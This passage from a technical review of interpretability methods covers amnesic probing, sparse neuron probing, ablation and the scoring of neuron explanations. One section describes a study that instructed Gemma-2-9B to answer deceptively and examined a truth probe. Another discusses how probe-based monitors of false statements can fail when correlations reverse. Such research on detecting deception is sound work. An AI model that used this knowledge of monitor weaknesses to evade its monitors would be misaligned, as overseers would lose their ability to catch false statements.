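| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

The start of a phrase is easier to decode than grammatical relations, but removing the phrase-start information does no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal, although six is a small number for such a comparison. The result that required removing 738 directions is weak evidence, because BERT's vectors have only 768 entries and random removal was nearly as destructive. The result for coarse part-of-speech tags is stronger, since removing them caused a drop of 32 points, compared with about 4 for random removal.

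The errors also fit the property removed. When BERT had to predict hidden words, removing the coarse tags lowered its accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT predicted words such as "rotate" and "say" instead of words such as "and" and "of".

A result for one layer may not hold for others. When words were hidden, removing phrase boundaries in the middle layers somewhat worsened BERT's predictions, so BERT may stop using them before the last layer. The method also removes only what a linear probe can read, and Elazar and colleagues caution that the probes may pick up other features that correlate with the property.

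### When the removal damages something else

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that a probe can use other features even when the property has its own axis and that axis alone is enough for 100% accuracy. Many linear classifiers, including those in amnesic probing, are trained to find the boundary with the widest margin, which is the distance to the nearest training examples. If another feature agrees with the property on those examples, using it as well widens the margin.

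For example, suppose the model has a task of its own and stores the task feature on a second axis. The probe predicts the sign of the property value, and the model's classifier predicts the sign of the task value. The training data contain the three texts below and their mirror images, with all signs reversed.

| Property value | Task value | Distance from boundary, property only | Distance from boundary, both features | Task value after removal |
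|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| 3 | −1 | 3 | 1.41 | −2 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.83 | −1 |

A probe that uses only the property has a margin of 1. Giving equal weight to both features raises the margin to 1.41, the widest possible, so training tends to produce this tilted probe. Removing this probe's direction replaces the task value with half the difference between the task value and the property value. The model's classifier never used the property, but it now misclassifies the third text and can't classify the first. A researcher using amnesic probing would wrongly conclude that the classifier had relied on the property.

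The two controls might not reveal the error. In a large space, random directions mostly have little overlap with the task feature. And a retrained classifier that is given the sign of the property can again classify all three texts and their mirror images correctly, even though the original classifier didn't need that information.

Kumar and colleagues found the same failure in trained models. They trained classifiers on texts that all had the same value of a property, so the classifiers couldn't learn to depend on it. They then removed the property with the same iterative method. In one test, the task was to detect contradictions between sentences, and the property was the presence of words such as "never". Accuracy dropped to chance whenever the property and the task label were correlated in the data used for the removal. Stopping the removal earlier didn't solve the problem. In an artificial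 dataset where the property and task labels agreed 80% of the time, the classifier had already become more sensitive to the property when its accuracy began to drop.

This is mainly a problem for positive results. If removing a property, and perhaps other information with it, leaves behaviour intact, as with phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer, the last step was probably not using any linearly readable information about that property. To check a positive result, Kumar and colleagues suggest first running the removal on a model known not to use the property, whose behaviour should not change.

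Another check is to measure performance on an unrelated task at the same time. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this with models that process both text and images, removing directions that separate text from images while the models reasoned about text alone. Two of the models, BAGEL and Janus-Pro, have separate pathways for generating and interpreting images. In BAGEL, removing a single direction from the generation pathway lowered the score on a spatial task by 16.8 points more than on a logical one. Probes could read spatial information from the interpretation pathway too, but removing directions there lowered performance in general, which gave no evidence that spatial reasoning in particular depended on them.

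### Splitting a truth probe into features

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe that does affect behaviour in *Decodability is Not Causality*. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively when judging factual statements as true or false. A known "truth direction" in the residual stream at layer 20 separated true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98.

They then used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model trained to rebuild activations from a few active features in a dictionary of 16,384. If feature i has activation fᵢ and direction dᵢ, the probe's output is approximately the sum of fᵢ (w · dᵢ) over all features. They ranked the features by the size of w · dᵢ, which measures alignment with the probe, and separately by how strongly a small change in fᵢ would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking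 had only 12 in common, though chance would give fewer than one.

The next step was to subtract groups of 16 features from the stream and count how often the answer changed.

| What they removed | Answers changed (%) | Relative shift in the probe's output |
|---|---|---|
| Features contributing most to the probe's output | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Features high in both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
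| Features to which the answer is most sensitive | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random features | 0.8 | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe moved the probe's output three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. A feature can point in the probe's direction and still contribute little because it is rarely active. Haufe and colleagues found something similar in brain data, where a channel can have a large weight but no signal.

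The study's title overstates these results. Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model does use something along it. The most effective group of features also came from the probe, through a learned selection that considered the features' activations as well as their alignment. Choosing features by the probe's geometry alone failed. Most of the changed answers went from "True" to "False". In a run with 800 statements, removing features high in both rankings changed 86 answers this way and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The ablation therefore made the model answer "False" more often without making it more honest. These results all come from one model, one layer and one SAE.

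Tiwari and colleagues give another reason not to trust a probe's largest weights. They also trained ordinary logistic-regression probes with different penalties on large weights. Training accuracy stayed at 98% or higher, but the probe with the strongest penalty shared only about 4 of its top 30 features with the probe trained without a penalty.

### Readable but unused, and used but hard to read

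A vision transformer trained to count shows the mismatch in both directions. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained the model on images of black squares and rectangles until it counted up to ten objects without errors. The model divides each image into patches, with one token per patch and an extra token, called CLS, from which it produces its answer. Huang and Chang used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run into another. If the second run's output moves towards the first run's, the copied activation influences the output.

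In the middle layers, linear probes could not reliably read the total count from a single object's token. But copying that token from an image with two objects into an image with one changed the answer from 1 to 2, even though the one-object image already contained the same object. In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with over 90% accuracy, but copying those tokens had no effect. Probes could also read the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but copying it changed the answer only in the last layers.

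Attention may collect information from the object tokens in the middle layers and write it to the CLS token. If this transfer is over by the final layers, the count in the object tokens can no longer affect the answer. Copying the CLS token in the middle layers has little effect, possibly because later layers keep writing to it. Patching replaces everything in a token, so the experiment is a more direct test of which tokens and layers matter than of whether the count does. The middle-layer tokens also seem to hold only partial information. When the source image had three objects and the target had one, copying one token raised the answer to 2 but never to 3.

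Language models show a similar gap for facts about categories. Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied relations such as "Paris is part of France" in four models. For each parent category they estimated a direction in the activations, and counted decoding as correct if the right parent's direction had the largest dot product with the activation for, say, "Paris". To test control, they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany at every layer:

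h + β‖h‖ (v_Germany − v_France),

where ‖h‖ is the length of h and β sets the strength. The edit succeeds if the model then gives Germany a higher probability than France. The table compares two of the models on the same examples.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B, decoding | Llama 3.1 8B, control | Qwen3 14B, decoding | Qwen3 14B, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
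| Persons | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organisations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

For organisms, decoding works slightly better in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B, but control succeeds less than a quarter as often. Poor tuning probably doesn't fully explain this, because Sakata and colleagues chose the settings for each model by its combined score on decoding and control. Despite the low control scores, Qwen3 may still use the parent category, either in a form that these directions miss or through copies that the edit doesn't change.

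The two measures can also diverge as a model trains. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) followed 12 properties through the training of two Pythia language models. At each stage, they measured how sensitive the prediction error was to small changes along the directions a probe used, compared with the directions of a probe trained on random labels. Decodability usually kept rising, while sensitivity often peaked early and then fell, or returned later. In the larger model, for example, the probe for nouns' broad meaning classes kept its accuracy long after sensitivity peaked. These results suggest that a probe's learning curve is a poor guide to when a property matters to the model's predictions, although low sensitivity to small changes doesn't rule out use.

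### Probes as detectors and as means of control

For some purposes it doesn't matter whether the network uses the property. Haufe and colleagues contrast a surgeon, who needs to know which brain areas support a function before cutting, with a device that lets a paralysed patient communicate through brain signals. The device only has to decode accurately, so a large weight on a channel that contains only noise helps if it cancels noise in other channels.

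Monitoring a language model is more like the second case. If the aim is to flag false statements, a direction that separates them from true ones with an AUC of 0.98 is useful even if removing it changes fewer than a fifth of the answers. In the counting model, one could read the count from the final object tokens even though the model no longer uses those tokens.

A detector still needs its correlations to hold on new data, so Kumar and colleagues' argument matters here too. The tilted probe in the example above is right about every training text. But it gets the sign of the property wrong for a text with a property value of 1 and a task value of −2, while a probe that used only the property would get it right. Tests of a monitor should therefore report accuracy separately for cases in which the usual correlation is reversed.

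Sometimes a decoded direction can also be used to control the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the edits by Sakata and colleagues succeeded 56% of the time on average across the five domains, compared with 0.14% for random directions of the same size. Such steering shows that the model responds to the direction, but not how much the model relies on it without intervention.

The edits also affected the model's answers about regions and continents. When the researchers moved a place to a country on another continent, the model ranked the new country above the old one in 30% of cases, the new region above the old one in 56% and the new continent above the old one in 63%. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the model's answers for the region and the continent stayed the same in 85% of cases. These results are hard to explain if the direction merely promotes a country's name. The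 continent also changed more often than the country, so the model can't simply be deriving the continent from its new answer for the country.

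## Can a probe pick out the neurons that matter?

A probe trained on a whole layer can at best show that some information is present among thousands of neurons. To find which neurons carry it, researchers first ranked neurons by the weights a probe gave them, and later limited the probe to a few neurons. Both methods are good at finding neurons whose activations correlate with a property, but such a neuron may also respond to many other things, and the model may work almost as well without it.

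### From probe weights to sparse probes

*What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (2018) introduced the simplest method, which trains a linear probe on all the activations and ranks the neurons by the absolute size of their weights. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) applied this method to pretrained language models with an elastic-net penalty, which penalizes both the absolute and the squared weights. The absolute part pushes many weights to zero, and the squared part lets neurons with the same information share the weight. By this measure, a few neurons were enough to identify interjections, while information about verbs was spread over many.

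Ranking neurons by probe weight has the problem that Haufe and colleagues found in brain imaging, where a channel may get a large weight only because it helps cancel noise in another channel. A sparse probe, which may use at most k neurons, reduces this problem. If one neuron carries signal plus noise and another carries only the noise, a probe with k = 1 has to use the first, though a probe with k = 2 will use both.

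Gurnee and colleagues developed sparse probing for feed-forward neurons in language models. Their method has five steps.

1. Build a dataset of texts with and without the property. The negative examples matter a great deal. If a dataset contains politicians' names and random words, the probe can't tell a neuron for politicians from a neuron for people in general.
2. Record every neuron's activation after the nonlinearity. For a property of a whole passage, such as its language, average each neuron's activation over the passage.
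3. Keep only the neurons whose average activation differs most between the two groups.
4. Choose k of them. Even a layer of 2,048 neurons has about 1.4 billion possible sets of three, so for small k an optimisation algorithm finds the best set without trying them all. For larger k, train a probe, keep the neurons with the largest weights, retrain on those, and repeat with fewer each time.
5. Fit an ordinary logistic regression to the chosen neurons and test it on held-out examples.

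They scored probes by precision (the share of flagged examples that have the property) and recall (the share of examples with the property that the probe flags). The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). They tested more than 100 properties, including programming languages, parts of speech and facts about people, on every layer of seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

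### What sparse probes found

The clearest single neurons responded to the context of a passage. One was active on French text, and another on the word "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages. When Gurnee and colleagues set such neurons to zero, the model's predictions got worse in the relevant context and hardly changed elsewhere.

For 21 compound words such as "social security" and "prime factors", the probes found many early-layer neurons that separated the phrase almost perfectly from cases where only one of its words appeared. On a wider range of text, these neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases. But the summed activations of three of them separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other word combination observed. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as superposition, because the three neurons all respond to "social security" but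 otherwise respond to different things.

A probe alone can't establish that interpretation. When one neuron predicts a property badly and several predict it well, the property may also be a union or a combination of simpler ones. For example, a model might have one neuron for each sport and none for athletes in general. Checking whether the neurons are active on the same examples can reveal a union, but not a combination such as "living female footballer".

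The number of neurons needed also varied with model size. Larger models tended to concentrate programming languages and facts about people in fewer neurons, while the number for parts of speech and compound words changed little. Some simple properties of the text were spread across more neurons in larger models. For instance, a small model may have a single neuron for capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting.

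### A good probe with a bad ranking

Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, objected that researchers usually judged a ranking of neurons by the accuracy of the same probe that had produced it. That accuracy depends on the probe as well as the neurons, so a strong probe can do well even with badly chosen neurons. They therefore tested each ranking with two different probes. Their "neurons" were the 768 entries of the word vectors in multilingual BERT, which are coordinates of the residual stream, so the results are more informative about the method than about feed-forward neurons.

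They compared three ways of ranking neurons. The first uses the weights of a linear probe. The second uses a probe that assumes activations are normally distributed, and adds one neuron at a time, choosing the one that improves the probe most. The third uses no probe and ranks neurons by how much their average activation differs between, say, past and present tense.

They tested 156 combinations of language, property and layer. In almost half, every ranking beat a random order, which in turn beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, one probe did better with random neurons, or even with those ranked lowest, than the other did with its own top-ranked neurons. The bell-curve probe was often more accurate, but it was also better at learning random labels for words, so some of its accuracy came from memorisation. When given few neurons, the linear probe did better with the bell-curve probe's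 ranking than with its own.

Gurnee and colleagues designed their exact search partly to answer this criticism. If the search is optimal, a low score can't be due to a bad choice among the neurons searched.

Antverg and Belinkov's second objection was that even a perfect ranking by information might not identify the neurons the model uses. To test this, they shifted the top-ranked neurons from their average for one value of a property towards their average for another:

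new activation = old activation + α × (average for the new value − average for the old value),

where α is larger for higher-ranked neurons. The intervention succeeds if the model then predicts the same word in a different form, such as "made" instead of "makes". The table gives the success rates in the last layer, with the number of neurons after which shifting more brought little improvement.

| Property | Probe weights | Bell-curve probe | Difference of averages |
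|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60 neurons) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The bell-curve ranking, which was the best for probing with few neurons, is the worst here for all three properties. The ranking without a probe does best on two of them and needs the fewest neurons on all three. The comparison favours that ranking, though, because it picks the neurons with the largest difference between their averages, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that difference. The largest α was 8, which moves a neuron far beyond its usual values. As with other steering, success therefore doesn't show how much the model normally relies on these neurons.

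Setting neurons to zero had much less effect than shifting them. For Spanish gender in layer 2, shifting 50 neurons made 49% of predictions wrong, and 37% of all predictions were wrong in the intended way. Zeroing the same 50 neurons made only 1% wrong, none of them in the intended way. In most cases, Antverg and Belinkov could zero about 400 of the 768 neurons in that layer without affecting the output.

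### Removing selective neurons

Research on image classifiers had already suggested that a neuron can respond very selectively without being very important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured a unit's selectivity as

(m − r) / (m + r),

where m is its average activation for the class that activates it most and r its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 for one class and 0.1 for the others scores 0.8. They then ablated units one at a time. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, selectivity had almost no correlation with the damage (0.095). In a larger network trained on the CIFAR-10 images, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective units tended to do less damage, although early layers accounted for most of this.

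They measured damage over all classes together, which can hide a large effect on a single class. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) ablated a unit that responded to beds in a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 15% for bedrooms and by 23% for youth hostels. Each class makes up 1/365 of the test, so even complete failure on one class would lower overall accuracy by less than 0.3 points. In general, the more selective units did less damage overall but more damage to the class they affected most.

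Selectivity is still an incomplete guide to which units matter. *Much Easier Said Than Done* (2022) found only a weak relationship between the units that linear probes identify and those that ablation identifies in four image classifiers. Selectivity combined with average activity better predicted the damage from ablation. This makes sense because zeroing a unit that is rarely or weakly active changes little. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) lists conflicting results from other networks, including a language study in which ablating units selective for linguistic features did more damage than ablating less selective ones.

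The effect of ablating a neuron can depend heavily on the size of the model. Gurnee and colleagues zeroed single French neurons in models of different sizes. In the smallest model, which has about 12,000 neurons, this raised the loss on French text by 8%. In the largest, which has about 524,000, it raised the loss by 0.2%. The neuron in the large model may be just as reliable a sign of French, but other neurons probably perform much of the same function.

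Ablating a few neurons can greatly reduce accuracy if the researcher selects them differently. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) used interventions to find the directions in Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream that carry the result of addition. They then selected the 28 neurons in layer 18 whose output vectors pointed most strongly in those directions. Zeroing these 28, about 0.2% of the layer, cut accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while zeroing all the other neurons in the layer left it at 86%.

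### A nearly perfect score for the wrong neurons

Probes can also mislead researchers about what a neuron responds to. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared neurons with the features of transcoders, which are separate models trained to imitate a feed-forward layer with a few active features at a time. Neurons did at least as well as transcoder features on a general set of 113 probing tasks. The exceptions were consistently the compound-word tasks from Gurnee and colleagues, so Shabalin and Piotrowski built a larger compound-word test.

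They chose 1,500 common two-word phrases from web text, each made of words that occur together much more often than chance would predict. Each phrase had 3,200 examples. Half contained the phrase, a quarter contained only its first word, and a quarter only its second. They trained sparse probes on the first six layers of several models, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate units.

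Transcoder features did better, but neurons still reached a mean AUC of 0.988. AUC is the probability that a random example with the phrase scores higher than a random example without it, with ties counting as half. Shabalin and Piotrowski then took the best single unit for each phrase and found the passage that activated it most strongly in a large sample of web text. In Gemma 3 4B, this passage contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and 0.0% of the neurons.

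The two figures for neurons are not fully comparable. Probes that used eight neurons averaged an AUC of 0.98 to 0.99 in each layer, so 0.988 is typical of them, but the check on the strongest activation used only one neuron. All the results in the table are for single units.

| Model and unit | Mean AUC, lowest to highest layer | Strongest activation on the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, neurons | 0.85–0.89 | 0.0% |
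| Gemma 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.96–0.99 | 75.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, neurons | 0.95–0.96 | 0.6% |
| Qwen 3 4B, transcoder features | 0.98–0.99 | 21.7% |
| Gemma 4 26B, neurons in specialised sub-layers | 0.87–0.96 | 20.1% |

The mismatch remains with single neurons. Qwen's neurons have AUCs at least as high as Gemma 4's, but their strongest activations almost never fall on the phrase, while Gemma 4's do in a fifth of cases. Gemma 4 has about nine times as many neurons per layer as Gemma 3 4B, which may leave more of them available to respond to specific phrases. Transcoders don't guarantee a match either. A differently trained transcoder for Qwen had a similar AUC to the one in the table, but its features matched only 2.6% of the phrases.

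An invented example shows how a high AUC can occur alongside such poor matches. Suppose a phrase makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens, and a neuron's activation is 1 on all of those tokens and on 5% of other tokens, and 0 on the rest. A random token from the phrase has a higher activation than 95% of the other tokens and ties with 5%, so the AUC is 0.95 + 0.05 / 2 = 0.975. The table compares a balanced test with ordinary text.

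| | Balanced test of 2,000 tokens | One million tokens of ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Active on the phrase | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Active on other tokens | 50 | 49,950 |
| AUC | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| Precision | 95% | 2% |
| F1 | 0.98 | 0.04 |

AUC compares a token in the phrase with a token outside it, so it doesn't depend on how rare the phrase is. Precision and F1 depend on the phrase's frequency, but they look excellent if the phrase is much more common in the test than in ordinary text. If the neuron's activation were 1 on the phrase, 10 on 5% of other tokens and below 1 on the rest, the AUC would still be 0.95, although none of the neuron's strongest activations would be on the phrase.

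The near-miss examples in the phrase test make this error harder to notice. They test whether a neuron needs both "social" and "security", but a neuron that also responds to "prime factors" scores just as well, because "prime factors" isn't in the test for "social security". Gurnee and colleagues found a similar problem with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. Its F1 score was above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and most of the others were on section headings.

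Several neurons together might still represent the phrase well. Suppose three neurons are each active on all 1,000 phrase tokens and, independently, on 5% of the others. All three would be active together on only about 125 other tokens in a million, so their joint activity would identify phrase tokens with 89% precision. The three "social security" neurons could work this way, and this is consistent with the much higher AUCs of the eight-neuron probes. The layer may therefore still represent these phrases, even though the 0.0% result shows that the best single neurons aren't specific to them.

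### What a probe can establish about one neuron

Probes are better at ruling out a description of a neuron than at confirming one. If a neuron were active only on French text, a threshold on its activation would separate French from other text in any correctly labelled dataset. A low score refutes the description, provided the probe can use both positive and negative activations of a gated neuron. If every neuron in a layer is tested this way and none scores well, the layer has no neuron dedicated to the property as the labels define it.

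A high score is evidence that the neuron's activation separates the examples in the dataset. To claim that the neuron responds only to the property, researchers have to record its activations on ordinary text, where other causes of activation appear at their natural frequency. Even a large sample can miss some of them. Gurnee and colleagues first examined one of their compound-word neurons on 300 million tokens. On 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on parts of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

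Even if a neuron scores high, other neurons may carry the same information. When two neurons do, a sparse probe needs only one, so finding the other requires removing the chosen neuron and searching again. The second neuron may also make up for the loss of the first in an ablation. To support a claim that the model uses a neuron for French, an intervention on that neuron should affect predictions on French text more than on other text. If it has no effect, the next step is to ablate the neuron together with others that carry the same information.

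Gurnee and colleagues made most of these checks for their French neuron, recording its activation on every token and measuring the effect of ablating it in several languages. The label "French" was still only approximately right, because the neuron also responded to French names and other words strongly associated with France in non-French text.

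## What must a good account of a neuron get right?

Some accounts describe a neuron in words, such as "this neuron responds to French." Others are mathematical, such as a transcoder that replaces a whole layer, or a circuit of a few hundred neurons that makes verbs agree with their subjects. Researchers judge these accounts by whether they predict the neuron's activations, reproduce the layer's output, preserve the model's predictions, or isolate the parts responsible for a behaviour. An account can do well by one criterion and badly by another, and some high scores have little to do with the account itself.

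### Predicting activations

The standard test for an explanation in words is the simulation score, which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, introduced. A language model gets the explanation but not the neuron's activations, and predicts an activation for every token in a set of texts. The score is the correlation between the real activations a and the predictions p:

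r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²],

where ā and p̄ are averages and the sums run over all tokens.

In an example from the research group EleutherAI, a neuron responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The table compares two explanations of the neuron on a five-token text.

| Token | Real activation | Predicted from "the word *stop*" | Predicted from "*stop* after *don't* or *won't*" |
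|---|---|---|---|
| Don't | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| at | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| that | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| stop | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The real activations average 1, and the broad explanation's predictions average 4. The numerator of the correlation is 4 + 24 + 4 + 4 − 6 = 30, and the sums of squared deviations in the denominator are 20 and 120, so r = 30 / √(20 × 120) ≈ 0.61. The precise explanation scores 1, even though its prediction for the first "stop" is twice the real value, because correlation ignores scale. The broad explanation would also have scored 1 if the text had ended before the second "stop".

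The score can therefore reveal that an explanation is too broad only if the texts include cases where the explanation fails. Bills and colleagues mixed the texts that activate a neuron most with random texts, which rarely contain such cases. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested how much this matters. For units in image and language models, they started with correct labels for each unit's concept and corrupted them in two ways, each of which should lower a good score. Deleting half of the positive labels simulates an explanation that is too narrow, and adding one false positive label for every true one simulates an explanation that is too broad.

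With ordinary sampling, correlation dropped for more than 99% of units in both the missing-labels test and the extra-labels test. When half of the sample came from the strongest activations, it dropped for 88% of units with missing labels but only 60% with extra labels. AUC, which doesn't depend on how rare a concept is, dropped for only 59% of units with extra labels. Of the 18 scores, only five passed both tests: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union (the number of examples with both the concept and an activation, divided by the number with either).

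*Detection* is a less demanding task for the scorer. Given the explanation and a passage, a language model predicts whether the passage activates the neuron. In a variant called fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model predicts whether they fit the explanation. Both tests come from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024). Detection doesn't test where in the passage the neuron is active or how strongly, and it is easy if the passages that don't activate the neuron are about unrelated topics.

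The way researchers build the test can also reveal the answers. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, reconstructed the marks in 1,001 fuzzing runs for features of GPT-2 small. Passages that didn't activate the feature had 3.6 marks on average, while passages that did had 1.9. Chen wrote a rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" unless a passage has the number of marks used for non-activating passages. Given that number, the rule was right 96.9% of the time (averaged over the two kinds of passage), compared with 83.8% for the language models that did the scoring.

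The language models didn't necessarily use the shortcut. When Chen removed it, the rule did no better than chance, but the score of the one original scorer that could be rerun changed by only 0.001. Researchers should compare every score with what they can get without the explanation. A simple way to do this is to shuffle explanations among features. On newly sampled texts, one commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations when it had the right explanation, and 0.013 when it had another feature's.

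Sort tests, from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), need no explanation of the unit being tested. A language model is given texts that activate different units and must match a further text to one of those units. This is hard if a neuron responds to many unrelated things. The result also depends on which texts are chosen. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used only the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features, but noticeably worse when the texts came from the whole range of activations. A unit may also pass just because the other units in the test are very different from it.

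None of these tests measures what the neuron does to the rest of the model. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. Bills and colleagues therefore also tried replacing a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones as the model ran. If the explanation is good, this should change the output much less than replacing them with their average. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, this took a lot of compute, so Bills and colleagues mostly relied on correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute. But *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) later found that even the most confident of these explanations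 had high error rates and little or no causal effect.

### Rebuilding the layer and its effect

For an account that replaces a whole layer, the usual measure is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If y is the layer's real output, ŷ the account's version and ȳ the average output, then

FVU = Σ‖y − ŷ‖² / Σ‖y − ȳ‖²,

summed over many tokens. A perfect copy scores 0, and an account that always gives the average output scores 1. Worse accounts can score above 1.

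FVU treats an error of a given size as equally bad in every direction, but later layers may be sensitive to some directions and ignore others. Another approach is to run the model with ŷ in place of y and measure how much its predictions change. One can measure the rise in loss, which depends on the probability of the token that actually comes next. But if the replacement improves some predictions and worsens others, the average loss may hardly move. The KL divergence compares the whole distributions:

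KL = Σ P(t) ln[P(t) / Q(t)],

where P(t) is the original model's probability for token t and Q(t) is the probability after the replacement. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

An invented layer shows how far FVU and KL can disagree. Its output is two numbers, and later layers use only the first, y₁, to predict "have" or "has". The probability of "have" is σ(y₁), where σ is the same function as in a linear probe. Two inputs occur equally often.

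| Version of the layer | Outputs for the two inputs | FVU | Probability of "have" | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (2, 20) and (−2, −20) | 0 | 88% and 12% | 0 |
| Account that keeps only the first number | (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | 0.99 | 88% and 12% | 0 |
| Account that keeps only the second number | (0, 20) and (0, −20) | 0.01 | 50% and 50% | 0.33 |

The account that explains only 1% of the variance (an FVU of 0.99) preserves the model's behaviour perfectly, because its error is in a direction that doesn't affect the model's output. Performance falls to chance with the account that explains 99% of the variance.

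Something similar happens in real models. Shabalin and Piotrowski replaced layers of Gemma 3 4B with only their most active neurons, followed by a linear map. The KL divergence was lower than with transcoders, but the FVU was much higher. They trained the map to reduce both errors, so the result is evidence about the neurons and the map together.

Averages over ordinary text can hide failures on rare behaviour. If an account ruins the predictions on one token in 1,000, a KL divergence of 2 on that token adds only 0.002 to the average. An exact copy of the layer also gets a perfect score on either measure without explaining anything, so comparisons need to hold the number of active units fixed.

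### Isolating a behaviour

A circuit is an account of one behaviour, so its tests use a measure m of that behaviour, such as how much higher the model scores "have" than "has" before choosing a word. Arora and colleagues use two standard criteria:

faithfulness = [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

completeness = [m(rest) − m(nothing)] / [m(model) − m(nothing)]

Here m(circuit) is the value when the researcher ablates everything outside the circuit, m(rest) is the value when they ablate only the circuit, and m(nothing) is the value when they ablate everything. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a lower completeness is better, despite the name.

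For example, suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with everything ablated, 4.6 with only the circuit left and 2.2 with only the rest left. Faithfulness is (4.6 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.9 and completeness is (2.2 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.3. The circuit alone produces most of the behaviour, but the remaining components can still produce 30% of it, so the circuit probably leaves out some components that matter. A circuit that includes the whole model trivially scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a circuit's size matters as much as its scores.

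Faithfulness is also an average. If the full model gives 5 on every sentence, and the circuit gives 9 on half of them and 1 on the other half, the circuit's faithfulness is a perfect 1 even though it is wrong about every sentence.

Both scores depend on the kind of ablation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 when the subject is plural and 1 when it is singular. Zero ablation removes the difference between singular and plural, but also the neuron's average contribution. Mean ablation over a balanced dataset sets the activation to 3, which removes only the difference. The neuron never takes either value without ablation. The mean also depends on the dataset. If every sentence in it had a plural subject, the mean would be 5, and mean ablation would change nothing on plural sentences. A researcher might then wrongly conclude that the neuron plays no part in agreement.

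### Random directions, other texts and other seeds

A good score means little if a meaningless unit would get it too. Heap and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs get similar automatic interpretability scores whether the transformer they are trained on has random or trained weights, and Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found much the same for SAEs with random feature directions, as Chen summarises their work. Comparing a unit with a random direction in a trained model tests whether the unit is special, while comparing it with units from an untrained model tests whether training made any difference.

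*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of why both random directions and other texts are necessary. Among questions from Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with a date, and in novels, they described characters taking things out of coats and briefcases. Each dataset suggested a clear but different meaning for the neuron.

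Two annotators looked for patterns in groups of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were random or strongly activated a neuron or direction. Both annotators found a pattern for 80% of 25 neurons, 82% of 33 random directions and 14% of 29 random groups of sentences. The neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

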